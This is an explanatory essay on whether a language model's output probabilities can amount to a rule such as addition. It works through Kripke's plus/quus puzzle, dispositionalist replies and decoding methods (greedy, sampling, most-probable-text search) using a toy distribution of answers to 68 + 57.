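# Whether a probability distribution over outputs can encode a rule and not merely a tendency

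## What a language model's output probabilities are, and what a rule is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A rule is a standard that makes outputs correct or incorrect, whatever anyone produces. For example, the rule for addition makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57 even if everyone answers 115. A tendency is how often a system produces something, and by itself it makes nothing correct or incorrect. A model's probabilities appear to describe tendencies. Whether they can also amount to a rule is disputed, and the dispute draws heavily on an older one in philosophy about what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another.

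### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or numerals, all from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of items. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the next step with an example small enough to work through by hand. The text so far is "refund", "order", "please", and the vocabulary has only four tokens, which stand for actions a customer-service system might take: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request.

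The network condenses the text so far into a vector, a list of numbers with two entries in the toy case and thousands in a real model. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, learned during training. To get a token's raw score, or logit, the network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, sums the products and adds a small constant. If the text's vector is (1.0, 0.5) and the vector for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), that token's score is 2.5. The other three tokens get 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

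These scores are not yet probabilities, since one is negative and they add up to 3.85. The usual conversion is a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over the whole vocabulary

In the toy case the four powers are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

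A power of e is always greater than zero, however negative the score, so softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, including tokens that would make nonsense of the sentence. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), the implausible tokens together typically receive a few percent of the probability. At 3 percent per step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and the rest of the text has to continue from it.

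Nothing in mathematics requires every token to have a probability above zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) treats softmax as one of a family of ways to turn scores into probabilities. Another, sparsemax, can give low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero. Many systems also trim the softmax probabilities. They keep the k most probable tokens, or the smallest group that holds, say, 95 percent of the probability, then drop the others and rescale. So a probability of exactly zero usually reflects someone's decision about how to use the model.

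Training determines what the probabilities measure. In the first stage, developers adjust the network to give high probability to the tokens that came next in an enormous body of text. Aboulalaâ concludes that a high probability means that text is typical, not that it is correct. An ungrammatical sentence gets a low probability rather than zero, and the training objective has no term for whether a statement is true. A second stage then shifts probability towards responses that human raters prefer.

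Training a language model to predict text does not show that it contains only tendencies. A network that learned to predict text may also have learned to add, because adding helps to predict text with sums in it. We have to study the trained network to find out whether it did. Concluding that the model contains only tendencies ignores the second stage of training and treats the objective that shaped the model as a full description of what it came to do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this sort of inference the redescription fallacy.

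### From probabilities to text

The network supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the toy case it looks up the order every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. One way to do this is to divide a line of length 1 into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities, generate a random number between 0 and 1, and choose the token whose piece contains that number. In the toy case, a draw of 0.70 falls just past the first piece, which ends at 0.637, so the system escalates the case. With either method, the decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the network computes new scores for the longer text, and this repeats until the output is complete. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

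People often describe language models as random, and this puts the randomness in the wrong place. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, with the same weights, the same text and the same numerical conditions the network computes the same scores every time. Chance comes in when the decoder draws, and even there the "chance" is normally an algorithm that will repeat its draws if started from the same number. Two different answers to one question are therefore compatible with a single, unchanged distribution behind both. (In commercial services small numerical differences between runs can shift the scores slightly.)

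For the same reason, Aboulalaâ advises against the phrase "predict the next best word". The network outputs the entire distribution, and choosing a word from it is a further decision with its own aims. Strictly speaking, a model has no answer to a question until somebody has also chosen a decoder. As of 2026, chatbots normally sample from the distribution after trimming some improbable tokens, with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Several leading models no longer let users change these settings.

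### Conforming to a rule and following one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) opens with the standard illustration of a rule, the number series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If someone writes the series by the rule "add 2", then 12, 14, 16 is a correct continuation and 13, 19, 20 is an incorrect one, regardless of how likely that person was to write either.

Someone who has written 2, 4, 6, 8 has conformed to the rule "add 2", meaning that the numerals match what the rule requires. The same numerals also conform to "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4", and to any number of other rules that agree so far. Ginsborg's *Wittgenstein on Going On* discusses a similar case from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A pupil who has learned to write out the "+2" series does it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests,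 he may answer that he went on in the same way. Up to 1000 his numerals fitted both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4", so no one could tell from the numerals alone which rule he was following, if either. A person copying digits off a lottery ticket might also write 2, 4, 6, 8 without following any arithmetical rule.

Following a rule takes more than conforming to it. The rule must also be the standard for the writer's output, so that a departure from it counts as a mistake. What this requires is controversial. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a machine can generate sequences that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because a rule-follower has to take part in a practice in which others can evaluate and correct the performance and ask for its justification. This is a demanding theory, and a person can reject it while still accepting that matching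 a pattern and following a rule are different things.

Noam Chomsky argued decades ago for a related distinction, between grammaticality and frequency. His famous example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, yet a statistical model might rate both as equally remote from English. Millière and Buckner report that modern language models handle syntax much better than Chomsky's argument would lead one to expect, but this success doesn't refute the distinction. Even if a model's probabilities matched grammaticality perfectly, that wouldn't settle whether the probabilities are what makes a sentence grammatical.

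### Plus, quus and Kripke's two demands

The most discussed version of the problem comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 and who now faces 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer is 5, because in the past the person used the word "plus" for a different function, which Kripke named quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out the definition:

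x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done agrees with both functions. Kripke grants that the sceptic's suggestion is wild. But it is not logically impossible, so if it is false, some fact about the person ought to show this.

The sceptic disputes which function the person's "+" stands for, not whether 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The question "68 + 57 = ?" has a correct reply only once the meaning of "+" is settled. For the sake of argument, the sceptic grants the person perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour. The sceptic concludes that if no fact singles out addition even then, there never was such a fact.

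Kripke makes two demands on any fact offered in reply. The first concerns the rule's extension, which is the set of answers that are correct under the rule. The fact has to determine that the answer is 4 for 2 + 2, 125 for 68 + 57, and the correct sum for every addition problem nobody has computed yet. A fact that fits addition and quaddition equally well does not meet this demand.

The second demand is that the fact be normative. It has to bear on what the person ought to answer, and so justify answering 125 rather than merely predict it. Kripke held that the relation between meaning and future use is "normative, not descriptive", and philosophers still disagree about how much that involves. Some, such as Daniel Whiting, think that meaning something by a word brings real obligations and permissions, though other considerations can override them. Others, including Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin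 Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, deny this. Almost all sides accept a weaker claim, that a meaningful expression has conditions of correct use. "Green" applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to others, whether or not this obliges anyone to do anything. The weaker claim is enough to separate a rule from a tendency. The stronger claim sets a much higher standard, which a table of probabilities is unlikely to meet on its own.

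Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models, with the training text in place of the person's finite past. They argue that a trained model's ability to give a probability distribution for any new input it can process does not resolve the problem, because nothing guarantees that the distribution extends correctly beyond the training cases. They also report that some models add almost perfectly when numbers are of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapses on longer ones. This failure shows that those models did not extend addition to the longer sums, but it does not settle which function, if any, they were following on the shorter ones, where plus and a suitably chosen quus agree.

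### A distribution over three answers

Suppose a model receives the question "68 + 57 = ?" and gives these probabilities to what comes next:

| Answer | Probability | How one could arrive at it |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.90 | Adding correctly |
| 115 | 0.07 | Adding but forgetting the carry: 8 + 7 = 15, write 5; then 6 + 5 = 11 |
| 5 | 0.03 | Applying quus |

The numbers are invented, and the errors are made large so that they are easy to see. Real models do better. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models on simple addition. Two Llama 3 models got every sum right, and the weakest model got 98.5 percent right. The probabilities in the example are also rounded, because softmax would give a tiny probability to every other token in the vocabulary. Ignoring those other tokens, scores of roughly 3.40, 0.85 and 0 would produce the probabilities shown.

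Each answer here counts as one token, which is realistic for some models but not others. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's recent open models and the newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits, while Qwen models split numbers into single digits. A model that splits numbers this way could produce the same probabilities one digit at a time. It would give 0.97 to a first digit of 1 and 0.03 to a 5 that ends the answer. After the 1, it would give about 0.93 to a 2 and 0.07 to another 1, and the final 5 would be almost certain. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives about 0.90 for 125, 0.07 for 115 and 0.03 for 5.

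This model prints 125 every time with greedy decoding. If we sampled from it a thousand times, it would print 125 about 900 times, 115 about 70 times and 5 about 30 times. The model and its scores are the same in both cases. What rule, if any, does its distribution encode?

Of the two minority answers, 115 looks like a slip, an output that breaks the rule the system is following. The other, 5, is a bizarre answer to an addition problem, but it is exactly what quus requires. Its 0.03 probability might also reflect a slip, or it might come from a second regularity that the system follows on some occasions, in which case the behaviour is a mixture. But calling any output a slip assumes an answer to which rule the system follows, and Kripke's argument from error relies on this circularity.

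There are five main candidates for the rule. The first is the most probable output, in which case 125 expresses the rule and the other answers are noise. The second is the whole distribution, including the 0.07 and 0.03. The third is a boundary between permitted and excluded outputs, regardless of how the probability is spread among them. The fourth is the mechanism in the network that computes the scores, for instance one that carries digits. The fifth is the practice, outside the model, of the people who mark 125 as right and correct the other two answers.

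## Why mistakes make it hard to read a rule off behaviour

Most people first reply to Kripke's sceptic that they would have answered 125 if anyone had asked them for 68 + 57. This reply appeals to a disposition, which is what a system would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A glass that nobody drops is still disposed to break. Similarly, two people who have never added 68 and 57 might give different answers if asked, and perhaps that difference makes one of them an adder and the other a follower of quus. Philosophers call this view dispositionalism. It seems to suit language models, because a network with a fixed decoder has a definite probability of giving each answer to any question it can process, and researchers can measure those probabilities. But people and models are also disposed to make mistakes, and Kripke thought this refuted the view.

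### The argument from error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who systematically forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19.

1. What Smith means by "+" depends only on the answers Smith is disposed to give.
2. Smith is disposed to answer 28 to "19 + 19 = ?".
3. So the function that Smith means by "+" has the value 28 for 19 and 19.
4. So 28 is the correct answer for Smith, and Smith has made no mistake.

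This can't be right, because someone can mean addition and be bad at it. The problem also isn't limited to Smith. For any answers a person is disposed to give, some function makes all of them correct, so on this view nobody could ever be disposed to break the rule they were following.

Saying that Smith means whatever function Smith computes when not making a mistake is circular, because it uses the rule to select the dispositions that were supposed to determine the rule. The answer 28 is a mistake only if Smith means addition. If Smith meant addition without carrying, 28 would be correct and 38 would be the mistake. Dispositionalists since Kripke have mostly looked for a way to exclude mistakes without mentioning the rule.

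### Gerrymandering, with and without probabilities

Robert Brandom gave the problem a more general form in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Any finite stretch of behaviour shows many regularities at once, and whatever someone does next will continue some of them and break others. An act is therefore irregular only relative to a regularity that someone has chosen. A theorist who wants to count an act as correct can always choose a regularity that the act fits. Brandom called this gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants. Adding dispositions extends the regularity to what people would do as well as what they do. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) explains that this still does not specify when someone would be violating the norm. Brandom's own solution brings in other people, who sanction deviant behaviour.

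Probabilities make the theorist's choice wider still. If a system gives one answer to each question and never slips, its behaviour at least rules some rules out: someone who answers 125 to 68 + 57 is not following quus perfectly. Once we allow slips, no behaviour rules out anything. Take any rule that requires some answer to the question, and count all the probability on other answers as slips:

the model's distribution = (1 − e) × the answer the rule requires + e × a distribution of slips

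Here e is the slip rate, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the required answer. For the model that gives 0.90 to 125, 0.07 to 115 and 0.03 to 5, this yields:

| Candidate rule | Required answer | Slip rate | What the slips consist of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 125 | 0.10 | 115 (70%) and 5 (30%) |
| Addition without carrying | 115 | 0.93 | 125 (about 97%) and 5 (about 3%) |
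| Quus | 5 | 0.97 | 125 (about 93%) and 115 (about 7%) |

Each row reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Sampling another million answers would measure those probabilities more precisely without favouring any row.

A slip rate of 97 percent is a sensible reason to doubt that someone is following a rule, but a low slip rate can't be part of the definition of following one. A child who has just started long multiplication may be trying to multiply and still get most of the problems wrong. Small errors also build up. If a system gets each digit of a sum right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get a 100-digit sum entirely right only about 37 percent of the time.

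A reasonable cap on the average slip rate also would not separate addition from a rule that differs from it on a single pair of numbers. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose a model gives the correct sum for each pair 90 percent of the time, and on 68 + 57 it gives 115 with probability 0.07 and 5 with probability 0.03, as before. If its rule is addition, its average slip rate is 10 percent. If its rule is "add, except that 68 + 57 is 115", the average is 10.0083 percent.

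The second rule seems wrong because it makes an arbitrary exception. David Lewis similarly argued that quaddition is a less eligible thing to mean than addition, because adding goes on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Boghossian's objection that Lewis's notion of naturalness suits physical properties but has no obvious extension to mathematical functions. Simplicity would not settle every case anyway. Addition without carrying takes fewer steps than ordinary addition, so anyone who appeals to simplicity also has to say how heavily to weigh it against a poor fit with the answers.

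### Warren's stable dispositions

The most discussed recent defence of dispositionalism is Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), whose title uses a common nickname for Kripke's version of Wittgenstein. Warren tries to screen out mistakes with three conditions, which Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, sets out before criticising them:

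- A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside the person is interfering with their general cognitive functioning.
- A disposition is general if the person acts on it in the overwhelming majority of situations of some class.
- An answer is stable if the ratio of other answers to it approaches zero as the number of independent attempts grows.

On this account, a person means addition by "+" if they have a general and stable disposition to give the sum in normal situations. None of these conditions mentions meaning or correctness, so the account appears to avoid circularity. In Warren's example, someone forgets to carry at the seventeenth step of a long addition. This is a mistake rather than correct quadding because the person has a general and stable disposition to carry at that step in normal situations.

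Warren also needs to deal with sums too long for anyone to finish. Guardo (2021) explains in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* that Warren credits people with a composite disposition for such sums, made up of their dispositions to carry out each single-digit step. This is an advantage when errors accumulate, because the system that gets 99 percent of its digits right can still count as adding if the single steps pass the test, even though most of its 100-digit answers are wrong.

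Our model does not pass the test under sampling. In n draws we should expect about 0.90n answers of 125 and 0.10n other answers, so as n grows the ratio of wrong to right tends to 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.11. A 90 percent success rate may or may not be an "overwhelming majority", but it is not stability. A more accurate model would also fail. With one error in a million, the ratio would tend to about one in a million, which is still not zero. Since softmax gives every token some probability, no model that samples from its untrimmed distribution has a stable answer to any question.

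Under greedy decoding the same model prints 125 every time, so the ratio is zero from the first attempt. With trimming, the ratio depends on the threshold. If the decoder keeps the smallest group of answers that holds at least 95 percent of the probability, 125 and 115 both remain, and the ratio tends to about 0.08. If the threshold is 90 percent, only 125 remains and the ratio is zero. So if Warren's test is read literally, whether the model means addition depends on a decoder setting. That is hard to accept if the rule is supposed to belong to the network.

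A person with a small constant chance of a careless slip on each fresh attempt would also fail the test, so it may seem too strict. But Guardo words the stability condition differently, counting an answer as stable if repeated checking tends to produce it. People who recheck a sum usually remember their earlier attempts and look into any disagreement, so their attempts are not independent draws. A model can do something comparable by sampling several answers and reporting the majority. With our probabilities, 125 is the majority answer 97.2 percent of the time with three draws and more than 99.9 percent of the time with eleven. The procedure's final answer therefore becomes stable, though single draws are still wrong one time in ten.

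However, majority voting and greedy decoding both stabilise the most probable answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the model gave 115 a probability of 0.60, 115 would become its stable answer, and Warren's account would imply that the model meant some function other than addition. The account already has the same implication for Smith if Smith forgets to carry every time, even when rested and sober. Berg adapts a non-mathematical example from Hilary Putnam, in which someone who can't tell elms from beeches calls both "elms", even in good light and with a clear head. On Warren's account, that person uses "elm" to mean elm or beech. But the person would agree that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them.

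Berg also shows that stability doesn't single out addition even when nothing goes wrong. A function called temporal quus requires the quus answer on every attempt whose number is prime (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on) and the sum on all others. Someone who always answers 125 departs from temporal quus on 25 of the first 100 attempts, 168 of the first 1,000 and 78,498 of the first million. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so the proportion of departures shrinks towards zero, and the person's answers count as stable for temporal quus as well as for addition. The same holds for our model under greedy decoding. The idea comes from a more general argument in Guardo's *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* (2023) that the sceptic can question the answer 125 even for a sum the person has already answered. Asking a model one question a thousand times does not avoid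 the problem of finite evidence, because the attempts are a finite series that can continue in different ways.

### Do "normal conditions" smuggle in the rule?

Much depends on what counts as interference. People need oxygen to add, yet nobody would say that oxygen interferes with their thinking. If the reason is that people add correctly when they have oxygen, then "normal" conditions are just those in which people add correctly, and the definition is circular. Warren tries to avoid this by counting situations as normal when they resemble those in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, which contained oxygen. Berg is not sure how persuasive this is but does not pursue it.

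The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry makes a stronger version of this objection. Suppose Jones reliably gives sums in normal situations. Jones may mean addition and be answering correctly, or may mean one of infinitely many other functions and be answering incorrectly. It is hard to see how a description of Jones's sobriety and surroundings could exclude all those other functions without mentioning that Jones means addition. A defender of Warren could reply that the entry confuses two kinds of consistency. Water is H₂O even though logic alone doesn't rule out the alternatives, and Jones's dispositions might similarly make it the case that Jones means addition. In the entry's notes, *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Miller and Sultanescu answer that they are instead asking on what grounds anyone could pick out the right normal situations without assuming what Jones means.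 I think Warren needs to answer this question and has not, though this does not prove that nobody could.

Warren admits that some errors may still occur in normal situations. Berg considers this concession fatal because, if Jones's dispositions in normal situations are what make answers correct, Warren has no standard by which to call an answer they produce an error. According to Berg, Warren tries to find conditions in which errors are rare, but the sceptic asked what makes something an error at all.

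For a language model, the closest thing to evolutionary history is training. The model first learns to predict existing text, which involves no sampling of answers. In later stages, it often samples whole answers, which developers score and use to adjust it. Warren's historical criterion would therefore count random sampling as foreign to the system based on its early training, but as normal based on its later training.

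### Is sampling a kind of interference?

C. B. Martin and John Heil proposed a different defence in 1998. A disposition can fail to take effect even in the right circumstances, whereas Kripke's argument assumes that someone disposed to give an answer will give it when asked. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, describe a fire that would burn the house down if it grew too hot, except that a heat detector would then drop steel plates around the fireplace. The fire would keep its disposition, but the plates would stop it from burning the house down. Philosophers call such an obstacle a mask or an antidote. (A sprinkler that put the fire out would be a fink, which removes the disposition itself.) Martin and Heil suggest that errors in arithmetic work the same way as the fire behind the plates. Someone who answers 456 to 189 + 277 may still have been disposed to answer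 466, but something prevented them from doing so.

Handfield and Bird accept that a sudden loud noise can mask a disposition to answer correctly, but they deny that a lasting feature of the person can. Suppose Joon's body does not make the enzyme that digests lactose, so Joon mixes the enzyme into milk and feels fine after drinking it. Joon is still lactose intolerant, but the intolerance is masked. Jim also feels fine after drinking milk, but because Jim's own body makes the enzyme. Nobody would say that Jim has a permanently masked intolerance, because Jim is not lactose intolerant at all. By the same reasoning, someone whose poor memory regularly makes them forget to carry does not have a masked disposition to answer correctly. Handfield and Bird are willing to make an exception for temporary internal causes, such as being drunk.

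Whether sampling is a mask depends first on where we draw the boundary of the system. Handfield and Bird illustrate this with a nuclear pile. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the whole system of uranium, control rods and a mechanism that drops the rods in an emergency is not. Likewise, we can treat the random draw as an outside disturbance to the network or as a working part of the chatbot.

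The masking defence fails for our model whether or not the random draw counts as part of the chatbot. If it does, the draw is internal and lasting, and the chatbot's disposition is to answer 125 nine times in ten. If the draw lies outside the network, the error still comes from the network's own scores, which give 115 a probability of 0.07, and the decoder draws in proportion to them. Greedy decoding prevents 115 from appearing without changing that probability, so if anything here is a mask, greedy decoding is the better candidate. The tendency to drop the carry is a feature of the network for as long as its weights stay the same, just as a poor memory is a lasting feature of a person.

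One of Handfield and Bird's objections does not apply to the model. If a person had one disposition to answer 466 and another to answer 456 to the same question, the two would seem to contradict each other. But Handfield and Bird restrict this worry to dispositions that always take effect, and grant that probabilistic ones can coexist much more easily. A sampled model can be disposed to answer 125 with probability 0.90 and 115 with probability 0.07 without contradiction. This still leaves the question of which disposition, if any, is the rule, which Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem. They think that it may have a solution, perhaps in an evolutionary account of what parts of the brain are for, but that defenders of dispositions had not yet started looking for one.

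### Guardo's question

Guardo's 2021 paper raises a related objection that would hold even if Warren's three conditions worked perfectly. Suppose the conditions pick out a set of dispositions that match addition for every pair of numbers. At the same moment, the same person also has a disposition to give wrong answers when drunk. Why should the sober dispositions, and not the drunken ones, determine what "+" means? We can't reply that the sober dispositions give the right answers, because those answers are right only if "+" means addition, which is what the dispositions were supposed to establish. In Guardo's view, Warren has shown at most that *if* correct use is use in normal conditions, we are not hopelessly wrong about most of our words. Neuroscientists who say that general knowledge is stored in the neocortex have to justify choosing the neocortex, for example with evidence from patients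 with brain damage. Guardo asks dispositionalists for a similar reason for choosing the sober dispositions.

The question is unusually concrete for a language model. The same network is disposed to print 125 every time under greedy decoding, nine times in ten under ordinary sampling, and less often at a high temperature. Choosing greedy decoding because it yields the correct sums is circular, since it assumes the rule that the behaviour was supposed to reveal.

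Another problem with appealing to ideal conditions is that they may change the thing we are trying to describe. Guardo gives the example of a diamond cup, which would break if someone first gave it the structure of ordinary glass. We learn nothing from this about the cup as it is. Similarly, what a model would answer after another month of training is a fact about a different network. Greedy decoding leaves the network unchanged, so it is at least a legitimate candidate for the ideal conditions, but we still need an argument for choosing it that does not assume the model's rule is addition.

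Guardo has since defended a kind of dispositionalism that gives up standards of correctness and revises the notion of meaning accordingly. On this view, our model would still have its three probabilities, but we would no longer ask which answers are slips. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must accept that dispositions provide no rule in the sense of a standard that sorts outputs into correct and incorrect.

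### Using all the dispositions together

Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, largely accepts the case against finding a privileged set of dispositions, and concludes that we should stop looking for one. On Jackman's view, all of a speaker's uses and dispositions contribute to meaning, though no single disposition is infallible or needs to be, and a particular use is a mistake when it conflicts with more deeply entrenched ones. Suppose I call a distant raccoon in poor light a "cat". This is a mistake because I would call it a raccoon up close and in good light, and because I also believe that cats don't turn into raccoons when the light improves.

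This handles Smith's case rather well. If Smith would count out 38 objects when putting two groups of 19 together, agrees that 19 + 19 must be one less than 19 + 20, and accepts the correction when someone points out the missing carry, then the answer 28 conflicts with most of Smith's use of "+". If none of this is true, and everything else Smith does fits addition without carrying, Smith plausibly means something else by "+". Jackman likewise accepts that enough entrenched dispositions in favour of quus would show that a person had, surprisingly, meant quus, rather than that there was no fact about what the person meant.

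If a model sometimes answers 5 to 68 + 57, we can ask it whether 68 + 57 is more than 68, have it write out the columns, or show it the answer 5 and ask it to check. If its responses are all inconsistent with 5, the 5 is isolated and looks like a slip. If it also answers 5 to 70 + 60 and defends the answer when challenged, the 5 belongs to a pattern, and a second regularity becomes a serious possibility. We can't distinguish these cases from the probabilities for a single question.

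Jackman applies the same approach to numbers too large for anyone to read. To add 1 to such a number ending in 7, I change the 7 to an 8 and ignore the digits in front. I am ready to ignore those digits however many there are, and this counts against any version of quus that departs from addition at some enormous number.

Applying this to language models raises two difficulties. First, Jackman starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, and it is unclear whether a model holds true whatever a random draw produces. Second, if it does, our model holds true both that the answer is 125 and that it is 115. Jackman's preferred way of weighing beliefs may help, since it gives weight to those the speaker would keep after noticing all the conflicts among them. For a model, we might look at which answers it keeps when it checks its own work.

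The other difficulty is how to weigh the dispositions against each other. Jackman leaves the exact method open, and argues that the sceptic has no right to demand a finished theory of meaning. That seems reasonable when nearly everything a speaker does supports the reading that they are adding. It is less satisfying when a model gets short sums right, drops carries in long ones and is inconsistent when it checks its own work. Different weightings could then assign it different rules, and Guardo's question would apply to the choice of weights.

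## The view that the rule is the most probable output

Some people identify a model's rule with the mode, which is the most probable item in its distribution over outputs. For our model's answers to 68 + 57 the mode is 125, so on this view 115 and 5 are slips. The view offers a reason to give greedy decoding a special status without mentioning addition. Such a reason is needed because favoring greedy decoding for its correct sums would assume the rule we are trying to find.

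### The case for the mode

As Hydari and Iqbal note, greedy decoding is deterministic when everything else is fixed. It therefore defines a function that gives an output for every sum the model can take as input, including sums nobody has computed. Kripke demanded a fact that settles the answers to such problems in advance, and the most probable output is at least the right kind of fact.

Taking the most probable answer to each question also singles out one rule, which slip rates alone did not do. The resulting rule has the lowest possible slip rate on each question. This selects addition over "add, except that 68 + 57 is 115", because the two rules differ only on 68 + 57, where 125 is far more probable than 115.

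The argument for choosing the mode comes from decision theory. Suppose an answer scores 1 if it exactly matches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the model's probabilities are the best information available. An answer's expected score is then its probability, so the best choice is the mode. Aboulalaâ also describes the mode as the choice for all-or-nothing scoring.

This view allows for a high rate of slips, because the most probable output can follow a rule that almost every sample breaks. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a model that has learned perfectly from 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake. Its samples would contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 would contain none (0.9^100). But each word is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the most probable story has no mistakes.

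Researchers who test models often treat the greedy answer as the model's answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) formally describes this practice, in which the tester runs greedy decoding once per question, extracts the answer, and reports the share that match the answer key. It also criticises the practice, because other decoders often reveal abilities that greedy decoding hides. Google used greedy decoding in its Gemini report, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that greedy decoding beat sampling on most of the tasks they tried. We would expect this if sampling mostly adds noise to an answer the model already has.

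### Three things called "the most probable output"

When an answer is a single token, "the most probable output" has only one meaning. For longer outputs it can mean any of these:

- The greedy text is the output of greedy decoding.
- The most probable whole text is the complete text, including the token that ends it, whose token probabilities have the highest product. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) defines this formally. Researchers call the search for it MAP decoding, short for "maximum a posteriori".
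- The most probable final answer is the one with the highest total probability once we add up all the texts that end in it.

The most probable output does not always begin with the most probable first token. Suppose a model begins its reply with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). After A there are two possible continuations, each with probability 0.5, and after B there is only one. Each reply beginning with A then has probability 0.3, while the reply beginning with B has probability 0.4.

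| Text | Probability | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 125 |
| A, second continuation | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 125 |
| B, only continuation | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 115 |

Greedy decoding starts with A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then produces a text of probability 0.30 whichever continuation it takes. It misses the most probable whole text, which has a probability of 0.40, because that text starts with the less probable token B. The text that starts with B gives the answer 115. However, the most probable final answer is 125, with a total probability of 0.60, because both texts that start with A reach it, though they explain the sum in different words.

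The greedy text agrees with the most probable final answer here, but it doesn't always. Suppose the first token is A (0.45), B (0.35) or C (0.20). Three texts start with A. They have probabilities of 0.16, 0.15 and 0.14, and end in 115, 125 and 125. The only text that starts with B ends in 5, and the only one that starts with C ends in 125. Greedy decoding gives 115, the most probable whole text gives 5, and the most probable final answer is 125, with a total probability of 0.49.

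Two texts can also share an answer but reach it differently. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that answers 2 + 2 either by guessing (probability 0.6) or by planning and calculating (0.4). Greedy decoding produces a guess of 4, which has a probability of 0.33. The most probable whole text calculates 4 and has a probability of 0.38. Together they give the answer 4 a probability of 0.71, but a guess that happens to be right only conforms to the rule of addition, while a calculation may be a case of following it.

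Sharpening the probabilities doesn't make greedy decoding a better approximation to the most probable whole text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that sharpening token by token differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole texts, and they call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. In the table's example, we can sharpen by raising the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling. Doing this token by token raises the share of texts that start with A from 0.60 to about 0.84, while doing it to whole texts lowers the share to about 0.39. As the power increases, token-by-token sharpening approaches greedy decoding, and whole-text sharpening approaches the most probable whole text.

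### When the most probable text is empty

The most probable whole text looks like the most principled of the three candidates, because finding it means comparing complete outputs instead of relying on short-sighted choices along the way. For years nobody knew what it usually was, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible texts of 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way for translation models to be searched exhaustively. Adding a token to a text can only lower its probability, so the search can abandon any beginning that is already less probable than the best complete text found so far.

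A search for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences returned an empty translation for 51.8 percent of them. On BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation, the most probable translations scored 2.1. Greedy decoding scored 29.3, and its translations were decent because it missed the most probable one 73.6 percent of the time.

Short texts tend to be more probable because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If a good 20-token translation has an average token probability of 0.7, its total probability is only about 0.0008. An empty translation needs just one token, the one that ends the text, so it is more probable than the good translation even if that token has a probability of only 0.001. For almost all English sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty.

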